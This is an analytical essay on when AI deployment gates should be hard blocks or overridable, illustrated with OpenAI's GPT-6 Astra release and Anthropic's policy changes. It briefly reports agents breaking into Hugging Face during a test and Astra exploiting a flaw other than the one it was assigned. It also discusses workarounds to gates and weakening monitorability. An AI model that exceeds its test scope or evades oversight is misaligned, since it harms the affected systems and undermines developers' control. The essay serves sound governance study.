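# When AI deployment gates should be hard blocks and when they should be overridable

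## What a release gate is and what decides how strict it should be

A release gate is a check that an artificial intelligence (AI) model must pass before its developer deploys it, publicly or inside the company. For the most capable models, developers usually ask whether the model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and whether its safeguards make that danger acceptable. Often these checks find little cause for concern. For example, Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach the company's higher risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy.

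Gates differ in what happens when a model fails. A *hard block* stops the release, and the people who want the release cannot lift it, though an outside party such as a regulator may be able to. An *overridable gate* stops the release unless an authorised insider decides to go ahead. Going ahead after a failure is an *override*, and a recorded decision to do so is an *exception*, which many laws and agencies call a waiver. Repairing a failed model and passing the gate on the second try is the intended use of the gate, not an override.

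### One model's path to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because OpenAI published an account at almost every stage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governed the release. It sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that passes the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that passes the Critical threshold needs them during development too.

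A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. Models first go through automated tests. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study.

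OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while work that met them continued. This was a partial pause, whereas the written rule called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard.

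The test results needed interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had met some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from memory and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Company experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The outside testing firm Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.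 OpenAI weighed this evidence and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. A different panel might have hesitated over the same results, so applying the threshold still took judgment.

The next step was a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions for release. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk, but the board of directors can reverse that decision. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Two days later it released the model, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, as Axios reported in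 *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Astra also had to pass a gate before OpenAI would use it internally. This gate consisted of new alignment evaluations, which test whether the model stays within its instructions and authority. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public release, although the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

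According to OpenAI, Astra failed early, the company strengthened its defences, and the model then passed without needing an exception. That account depends on someone inside the company declaring at the right moment that the model has crossed the threshold, and critics doubt that OpenAI always does so. In July, a Fortune article (2026) on whether OpenAI had already crossed its own safety limits quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who argued that an earlier internal model also appeared to meet the Critical criteria. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that OpenAI had not said who decided on the August slowdown, and that the company had broken up its preparedness team the month before.

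A gate also does nothing where no threshold exists. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026 on a cyber-attack exercise called TLO. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the exercise in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's safety policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no protocol under that policy.

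### How strong a gate can be

Software engineers have long separated the question of whether something passes a test from the question of what happens if it fails, and the same distinction applies to testing a model. HashiCorp, an infrastructure software company, makes Sentinel, a tool that checks proposed changes to computer systems against written policies. HashiCorp's *Manage policies* describes three settings. An advisory policy only reports a failure. A soft-mandatory policy halts the change, but any user with the right permission can override it case by case. A hard-mandatory policy halts the change until someone fixes the problem. HashiCorp's *Enforcement levels* explains that the setting is kept outside the policy, so engineers write the test once and an operator chooses how strictly to enforce it when deploying it.

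AI release gates need a finer scale, because much depends on who may lift the gate.

| Strength | What follows a failed check | Who can let the release proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The failure appears in a report | Nobody has to; the release continues |
| Dismissible warning | The release waits for a click | The person making the release |
| Dismissal with a reason | The release waits for a written explanation | The person making the release |
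| Second person's approval | The release waits for a colleague's consent | Another authorised insider |
| Outside party's approval | The release waits for consent from outside the company | A regulator or other external body |
| No override | The release waits until the model passes | Nobody |

Advice is barely a gate at all. The next three rows are overridable gates, and the last two are hard blocks. The line between them falls at the company's edge because a second approver, however conscientious, usually answers to the same chief executive as the person who wants the release. (Hospital software draws the line elsewhere: there a "hard stop" either prevents an order or lets it through only if a third party agrees.)

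A second approver can make a gate much stronger. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a design for high-impact generative AI in which separate security and safety approvers must each sign a release package. Their approval expires on a set date, and any material change to the system cancels it. The model stays offline if a signature is missing or a measured risk exceeds its limit.

A single release process can include gates of different strictness. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, in which the operator sets each measurement to observe, review or block. Critical failures on a fixed list, including leaked personal data and leaked secrets, block the item whatever the setting. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, similarly recommends hard caps on catastrophic events and graded treatment for low-severity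 leaks of context. Both designs make the gate stricter when the possible harm is greater. Severity is a sensible starting point, but the arithmetic below shows that it cannot determine how strict a gate should be on its own.

AI developers' own frameworks are harder to place on the scale. Some stop release or development when a model crosses a threshold, as Ziosi and colleagues note, while others call for more safeguards at each threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of these frameworks and found that most hedge significant actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

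A gate can be worded as a hard block and still leave the decision to insiders. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk. But OpenAI's staff decide whether the risk is acceptable, and they use "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The gate is therefore overridable in practice, because a chief executive who wanted to release a doubtful model could interpret the evidence more favourably without breaking the rule.

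### Two errors, and what each costs

A gate can err by allowing a harmful model to be released or by blocking a safe one. The first error can cause enormous harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Blocking a safe model does less harm per case than releasing a dangerous one, but the harm does not fall only on the developer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a larger training run still on hold and "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of this stemmed from an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, so it cannot all be attributed to the Astra gate.

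Astra's safeguards after release show more clearly how restrictions can also hurt defenders. Security teams sometimes need to write a trial attack to learn whether a flaw in their own software is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its default safeguards and 92% with the special access that OpenAI grants to vetted defenders. Most of what the default safeguards stopped was therefore work that the model could do and that defenders had reason to want. A gate that withheld the whole model would deny this help to every defender.

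The harm from releasing a model and the harm from blocking it both depend on what people could do without it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of releasing models whose parameters anyone can download, recommends that a release memorandum estimate how likely each class of user is to get the capability if the developer withholds the model and if it does not. If attackers already have an equivalent tool and defenders do not, a block protects few people and hurts many. If the model would be the attackers' first such tool, the case for blocking is stronger.

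### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a model has failed its gate. Let *p* be the chance that releasing it would be harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful model is released, and *D* the loss if a safe one stays blocked.

With a hard block, no harmful model gets out and every safe one stays in. The expected loss is therefore

(1 − *p*)*D*.

With an overridable gate, people look at the failed model and decide. Let *a* be the chance that they release it if it is harmful, *b* the chance that they release it if it is safe, and *c* the cost of running the process. Harmful releases then contribute *paH* to the expected loss. Safe models that reviewers wrongly keep blocked contribute (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*D*. The total is

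*paH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*D* + *c*.

Subtracting what the two expressions share leaves a short test. The hard block is better when

*paH* + *c* > (1 − *p*)*bD*.

The left side is the downside of allowing overrides, which consists of the harmful models they let out and the burden of the override process itself. The right side is the benefit of releasing safe models that a hard block would have held back.

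Suppose a failed gate is right one time in ten (*p* = 0.1), blocking a safe model causes a loss of 10, reviewers release 90% of safe models, and the override process adds no loss (*c* = 0). The right side is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

| Loss from a harmful release (*H*) | Chance of overriding for a harmful model (*a*) | Cost of overrides (*paH*) | Benefit of overrides | Better gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
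| 1,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 8.1 | Hard block |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 8.1 | Overridable |
| 100 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 | Hard block |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. They show that the better choice can change with either the stakes or how well reviewers catch harmful models. Overrides become worthwhile in the second row because the stakes are a tenth of those in the first. In the bottom row the stakes are still low, but reviewers approve nine in ten harmful models, so the hard block is again slightly better.

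With a free process, the test also has a form that isolates the reviewers' skill. Overrides are worth allowing when

*b*/*a* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*H*/*D*].

The ratio *b*/*a* measures how much more readily reviewers release a safe model than a harmful one. In the top two rows it is 4.5. It needs to be about 11 in the high-stakes case and about 1.1 in the low-stakes case, so the same reviewers are easily good enough for low stakes but far from good enough for high stakes. In the bottom row the ratio is 1, so the reviewers cannot tell safe models from harmful ones. If overrides did better than a hard block even with these reviewers, it would be sensible to conclude that the gate should not stop releases.

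*p* deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It is the chance of harm *given a failure*, so it depends on how common harmful models are as well as on how good the test is. Suppose 2 candidate models in 100 are harmful, and the test fails 90% of those and 10% of the safe ones. Of every 1,000 models, it fails 18 harmful ones and 98 safe ones, so only about 16% of the models that fail are harmful, even though the test sounds accurate. Cautious thresholds also lower *p*. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, which is prudent when the stakes are high but subjects more safe models to the stricter requirements. A competent second review is therefore more useful when the trigger is more cautious.

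### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the model, a blocked release stays blocked. Real developers can repair an AI system and try again, as OpenAI did, and then *D* is mostly the loss from delay. For Astra, the delay was a little under four weeks, from the August announcement to release. Developers can also release to fewer people, which lowers both *H* and the loss from holding back. A hard block that leaves these options open causes much less loss than one that ends the project.

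A more serious omission is the *workaround*, a way of getting the blocked result without passing the gate or recording an exception. A team might ship a new model as a minor update to an old one, or keep it off the market but let thousands of employees and contractors use it. The expected-loss model assumes that a hard block stops every harmful release. If one harmful model in ten gets round it, the total expected loss under the hard block in the high-stakes case above rises from 9 to 19, against 20.9 for the overridable gate, which removes most of the hard block's advantage. At one in eight, the hard block has the higher expected loss, counting only the harmful models that get round it. A workaround may also leave nothing to examine afterwards, whereas an override leaves a record of who decided what, if the company keeps one.

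The model also treats *p* as fixed, but the gate may change how carefully people prepare for it. Engineers who know that nobody can lift a block may start on safeguards months earlier, so that fewer dangerous AI models reach the gate. Or they may rely on the gate and check less themselves. If everyone expects to get an override, the test can become a formality. A strict rule can also shift the argument to whether the AI model has crossed the threshold at all. A generous reading of the evidence then has the same effect as an override but looks like an ordinary pass.

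The values in this calculation have to be estimated from evidence. How often a gate is right when it fails a model determines *p*, and a gate that mostly fails safe models is a poor candidate for a hard block unless the rare harmful one would be disastrous. A high override rate alone is weak evidence of how well people override, because *a* and *b* can both be high, and only a review of individual decisions can separate them. It also matters whether requiring a reason improves people's decisions, because writing and reading reasons adds to *c*.

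A fault in the gate itself can also make it stricter than intended. HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies* explains that a syntax error in a policy turns an overridable gate into a hard block, because Sentinel cannot evaluate the policy and nobody can override the result. Correcting the file fixes the problem, but a faulty test of a model's ability to help build a weapon could take far longer to diagnose. Pressure on reviewers also matters, because those who release one harmful model in five on a quiet afternoon may release many more when a rival has just launched and the chief executive is waiting. In the low-stakes case above, a rise in *a*, the share of harmful models that reviewers release, from 0.2 to just over 0.8 is enough to make the hard block the better choice.

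## The case for blocks that nobody inside the company can lift

Supporters of hard blocks worry about the pressure on even careful developers when a model is ready, customers are waiting and a rival launched a week ago. Some of these supporters help run AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wanted to turn companies' safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

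### Irreversible releases

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can tighten the filters, cut off a user or shut the model down. It loses these options once it publishes the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that people can then copy, retrain and pass on the model out of the developer's sight, and that malicious users can strip out its safeguards. If the developer later learns that it misjudged the danger, it can do nothing about the copies.

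A block can be justified for a model whose weights will be published even when it isn't justified for a hosted release of the same model. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of being harmful, and six months of study would settle the question. A harmful model causes a loss of 5 for each month that people can use it, and withholding a safe one causes a loss of 1 a month. Withholding the model during the study has an expected loss of 0.9 × 6 × 1 = 5.4. Hosting it during the study and withdrawing it if the study finds it harmful has an expected loss of 0.1 × 6 × 5 = 3, so a hosted release is better. But if the developer publishes the weights and the harm lasts five years, until defences catch up, the expected loss is 0.1 × 60 × 5 = 30, so blocking the release during the study is better.

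OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological know-how. OpenAI's study concluded that the release could add new biological risks. Other developers' open models did about as well, and OpenAI released the model. Open weights let outside researchers study and adapt a model, and they spread power beyond a few companies, so blocking their release deprives the public of those benefits.

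Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If so, a failed test deserves more deference than a passed one. But many models fail because the developer cannot rule out danger, even though no test has shown it. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states build weapons of mass destruction, and warned that a clear answer at the next threshold might soon be impossible.

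False alarms are therefore a serious objection to hard blocks, but high stakes can outweigh many of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the test failed 18 harmful models and 98 safe ones. If reviewers would release 90% of those safe models and 20% of the harmful ones, a hard block is still better whenever releasing a harmful model does more than about 25 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. A weapon that could kill thousands easily meets that condition when the alternative is a few months' delay. Hard blocks become harder to defend as tests get worse at clearing safe models. If the test failed every model, the threshold would rise from about 25 times to about 220.

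### A rule made before launch day

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's safety policy "binds them to a mast" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reaches the Sirens and tells them to ignore his later orders. A developer does something similar when it commits to a threshold before anyone knows which model will cross it or how much money a delay will cost.

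By launch day, the people deciding whether to release a model have a great deal to lose by delaying. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf's point holds even if executives sincerely fear the technology, because they can still give too much weight to evidence that favours a release.

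Economists have a version of the argument that needs no bias at all. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set it out in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Their policymaker means well, understands the economy and never changes its aims, yet still abandons a good plan. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses:

1. The government announces that it will not build flood defences there.
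2. Builders ask what the government will do once people live on the plain. By then, defences will be worth their cost.
3. The builders expect the government to relent, so they build.
4. The government does relent, and pays for defences that nobody should have needed.

In symbols, let π be the later policy, *x*(π) what people do earlier because they expect that policy, and *S*(*x*, π) the value of the outcome to society. A government that can bind itself chooses π so that

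∂*S*/∂π + (∂*S*/∂*x*) × (d*x*/dπ) = 0.

A government that decides later treats *x*, what people did beforehand, as settled. It therefore drops the second term, which is the policy's effect on *x*, and solves ∂*S*/∂π = 0. Each later decision is correct when it is made, but the overall result is worse.

A block that nobody can lift gives engineers a reason to do safety work early. Suppose that if they spend 2 on safeguards early, the model will pass its gate. If they skip this work, the company can either block the model and lose 10, or release it and accept an expected harm of 6, most of which falls on outsiders. On launch day, an override is the better choice because 6 is less than 10. Engineers who foresee the override will work on new features instead of safeguards, and the total loss will be 6. If nobody can lift the block, skipping the work means losing 10, so the engineers do the work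 and the total loss is only 2. Giving up the override therefore reduces the total loss, even though using it would have been right on launch day. The engineers have to do work they would rather have skipped, but outsiders avoid a larger harm.

This result holds only if engineers believe the block will hold, can meet it, and would not have done the work anyway. If a safeguard fails for reasons that nobody could foresee, the block causes a loss of 10 and improves nobody's behaviour. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker also knows how the economy responds, whereas a developer writing a threshold two years ahead is partly guessing. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic raises this objection in his defence of looser commitments, which thezvi summarises. He argues that companies lack the information to choose binding commitments well, and that Anthropic had chosen some badly. That is a good reason to bind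 a company on few things, but a weaker reason to bind it on none, since the people deciding on launch day may know more about the model but can no longer influence the early work.

### Discretion up to a limit

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos study how to limit the future choices of someone who will later have useful information. Their example is a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. In some months this person will need the money, but nobody else can verify the need.

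Let θ be the size of the need, *c* the amount spent and *k* the amount saved, and let *U* and *W* be the values of spending and saving. When making the plan, the person values the outcome at θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*). When the time comes to spend or save, the person values it at θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*), with β between 0 and 1, and so gives saving too little weight. This has the same effect as inflating the need from θ to θ/β. If β is 0.8, every need feels 25% larger than it is.

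The best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, which amounts to a cap on spending. Under a condition on how often needs of different sizes arise, the cap is the whole rule. The person chooses freely below it and gets no exceptions above it. The cap starts to bind at the need θ* for which

θ*/β = the average of all needs at or above θ*.

At that point, the amount a tempted person asks for equals the amount that is right for the average person with a need that large or larger. If needs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, θ* = β/(2 − β), which is two-thirds when β is 0.8 and one-third when β is 0.5, so a stronger bias calls for a tighter cap. Requiring a written justification above the cap would not help in this model, because nobody can verify it and a tempted person would write one too.

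For a release gate, spending corresponds to accepting risk, and the need is whatever makes the release valuable, such as defenders' need for a tool. β is the weight managers give to safety on launch day relative to the weight they gave it when they wrote the rule. The result supports letting insiders grant exceptions only up to a fixed level of remaining risk, much as Airbus's flight software leaves pilots free within limits they cannot normally exceed. It supports making some gates hard, but it equally supports leaving others overridable.

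The translation can fail in several ways. If insiders measure the risk by "holistic judgment", as at OpenAI, their bias will affect the measurement instead of the decision. The size of the bias may also change, so a cap that suits a quiet month may be too loose in the week of a rival's launch. If the people who claim extreme urgency are usually right, the cap should be higher. And if an outsider can check the claim, a cap with no exceptions is no longer clearly the best rule.

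### Whether an outsider should be able to lift the block

A block that nobody can lift is credible because there is nobody to lobby for an exception. A model that fails can still pass after it is repaired. But if the test is faulty, a safe model can't be deployed until someone fixes the test, and if attackers get a comparable model in the meantime, defenders won't have the blocked one. Pachocki wants mandatory safety bars but still calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.

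If only an outsider can lift a block, someone can still correct these mistakes. Suppose a developer says that hospitals need its model to repair a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Releasing the model on the developer's word alone would be unwise, but a regulator that confirms the need can allow the release. The regulator needs enough expertise and access to check the claim, or it will depend on the company for its evidence.

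Moving the decision outside the company removes the financial stake but not the flood-plain problem, which Kydland and Prescott described in governments. A regulator facing a finished model, impatient hospitals and a foreign competitor has much the same reasons to relent as a government facing houses built on a flood plain. It may also want its own country's companies to stay ahead. An outside body therefore needs rules too. These could let it lift a block because the test was wrong, or in a kind of emergency they described beforehand, but not because the developer started work on its safeguards too late.

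Another weakness of a self-imposed block is that the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it removed its 2023 pause commitment. thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change instead of quietly editing the policy just before a release, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it made later cooperation between companies and governments harder. A gate is overridable if the board can delete its threshold and release the model the next day, even if the policy calls it a hard block.

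Supporters of hard blocks can answer that insiders should not control the amendments either. A legislature can put the rule in a statute, as some do when they ban products or let a regulator suspend them. A company acting alone can require that any loosening apply only to models whose training starts after the change, to stop anyone from rewriting the rule for a model already at the gate. This protection is weaker than a statute because the company can remove it.

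### A limit that binds rivals

One company's restraint may simply hand the lead to a less careful one. Whether it does depends on what each company expects the others to do. Suppose two developers can each hold back or race, with these payoffs for the first:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 8 | 4 |

The company and its rival would both like to hold back together. But if *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, the company should do so only when 10*q* > 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so *q* must exceed two-thirds. If the company thinks its rival would override its own gate half the time, it will race. A block that the rival cannot lift could reassure the company. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, however, no assurance about the rival would be enough, and someone would have to penalise racing.

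To avoid holding back alone, Anthropic's earlier policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This left Anthropic to judge what its rivals were about to do, so a mistaken guess could lift the block. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. But the essay also proposes legislation with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A company can refuse to stop alone and, without contradicting itself, support a law that slows all its domestic competitors, although such a law does not bind foreign ones.

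OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote with the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that the rules should be shared so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and says that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

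OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each correct next piece of a text with *N* pieces, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ].

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's *loss*. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards and published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors judge the company's progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by sharing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. As Kaplan describes the plan, each developer would promise not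 to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

A number suits a hard block because it leaves less room for generous interpretation on launch day. Developers can measure perplexity after the first stage of training, before most of the pressure to release has built up. But perplexity misses a great deal, because, as Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in training data and in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's figures show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from later training. A limit on perplexity alone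 could have treated those two models as nearly equal, and a developer that reached the limit could keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning.

The proposal is also not yet specific enough to evaluate as a block. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, the education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the proposal as it stands, but it would be too harsh if companies went on to agree on numerical limits and an outside checker. In the two-company example, a promise that nobody checks raises *q* only as far as the rival already trusts the company making it.

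The choice of checker could matter soon. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI was becoming less able to monitor its models by reading their written reasoning, its main way of monitoring them. A first limit that depends on monitoring might therefore stop OpenAI's next large training run. Without an outside checker, OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had reached that limit.

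## The case for gates that can be overridden with a recorded reason

The most detailed evidence for overridable gates is Anthropic's account of what went wrong with the fixed thresholds it used to govern releases for more than two years before loosening them. Its first safety policy, in 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, it credited the old rules with some successes but called the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Somebody has to interpret an ambiguous result, and people who favour overrides would rather have a named person do so openly, with a written reason, than have staff quietly decide the outcome through how they read the test.

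### Tests that leave the question open

Biology is Anthropic's main example. Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Stronger models are available by the time such studies end, so a gate that required certainty might never open. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards before it knew whether it needed them, which shows that discretion can add caution as well as remove it.

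The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research requires fine judgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, a model meets this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. In the policy's example, if normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, double the rate is an 81-fold gain.

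Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 gives a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two.

Nobody can measure AI progress that finely. Suppose the estimate's errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 0.2. A reading of 1.97 then means about a 44% chance that the true factor is at least 2, and a reading of 2.03 means about a 56% chance. A hard block would stop the second case and ignore the first, although the evidence is nearly the same. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by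 mid-July, while Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it.

A hard block can account for a noisy measurement by setting the limit lower. With the same standard error, a block that trips at 1.67 leaves at most about a one in twenty chance that a model just under the limit has really reached 2. But the lower limit also stops many models that are nowhere near doubling the pace of research, and overrides are meant to let those models through.

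### Rules written too early

Developers have to write a threshold before the model it will govern exists. Anthropic's early policies listed the controls that each future level of capability would need, but the company now calls such lists "overly rigid". It prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and to choose the controls later. One early threshold covered a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. By 2024 Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level originally set, did not call for the stricter safeguards the threshold would have triggered, so it changed the threshold to prompt more testing instead.

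Small rules can also give the wrong result in a particular case. In a public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a round of tests that it finished three days after a three-month deadline. The company says that staff used the extra time to draw out the model's abilities more fully, and that this improved the tests. A recorded exception suits a case like this because the delay did little harm, an outsider could check the reason, and the record suggested that the deadline was too short. Anthropic later extended it to six months.

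The same log also shows why an exception that looks harmless may not be. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show what it can do, which can make a dangerous model seem safe. Anthropic judged the risk to be low, and it may have been, but Anthropic was assessing its own work.

Some requirements are beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft, whose highest standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. The report describes that standard as "currently not possible". A hard block tied to it would amount to a ban on any company that honoured it. Anthropic says it could have defined its later safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. People who know they can never lift a rule have a reason to write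 a weak one. With an overridable gate, a company can keep the demanding standard and admit each time it falls short.

The people who write a rule also can't foresee every case. Boeing has traditionally given pilots final authority over flight software for much the same reason. A threshold tied to GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's original hacking test, for example, might have partly measured what the model had memorized.

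The first success that Anthropic credits to its policy, however, came from a hard requirement. Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because the policy required it to meet a standard before deployment. The new version of the policy relies more on public goals, which Anthropic grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. Engineers may work as hard towards a goal as towards a condition of launch, but the filters are not evidence that they will.

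### What waiting costs other people

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives people who protect computer systems an advantage that attackers have yet to match. If attackers will catch up on a given date whatever one developer does, each month of delay leaves defenders one month less to use that advantage. A two-month hold uses up a third of a six-month window, but only a twelfth of a two-year one. How much a block hurts defenders therefore depends on how far behind the attackers are, which the people writing the policy could hardly have known a year earlier.

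Delaying a deployment can postpone real benefits. In its yearly report on its public benefit mission, Anthropic (2026) says that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid team used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

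These are the company's own examples, and they show the value of having such models at all, which is much larger than the value of getting the next one a month sooner. A clinic that already uses one model loses little by waiting for a slightly better one. The argument that delay does harm is strongest for security flaws, because someone else may find them first. Even then, a developer can give vetted defenders early access while holding back the general release, as OpenAI did with Astra.

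### If one developer stops alone

The pause commitment that Anthropic removed was close to a hard block. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as requiring the company to stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped the commitment because of what it calls a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

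A small calculation shows when this would be true. Let *h* be the expected harm per user of the careful developer's model and *H* the harm per user of its rivals' models. If the careful developer withdraws, a fraction *d* of its users move to those rivals. Withdrawal removes *h* and adds *dH* for each original user, so it makes things worse when

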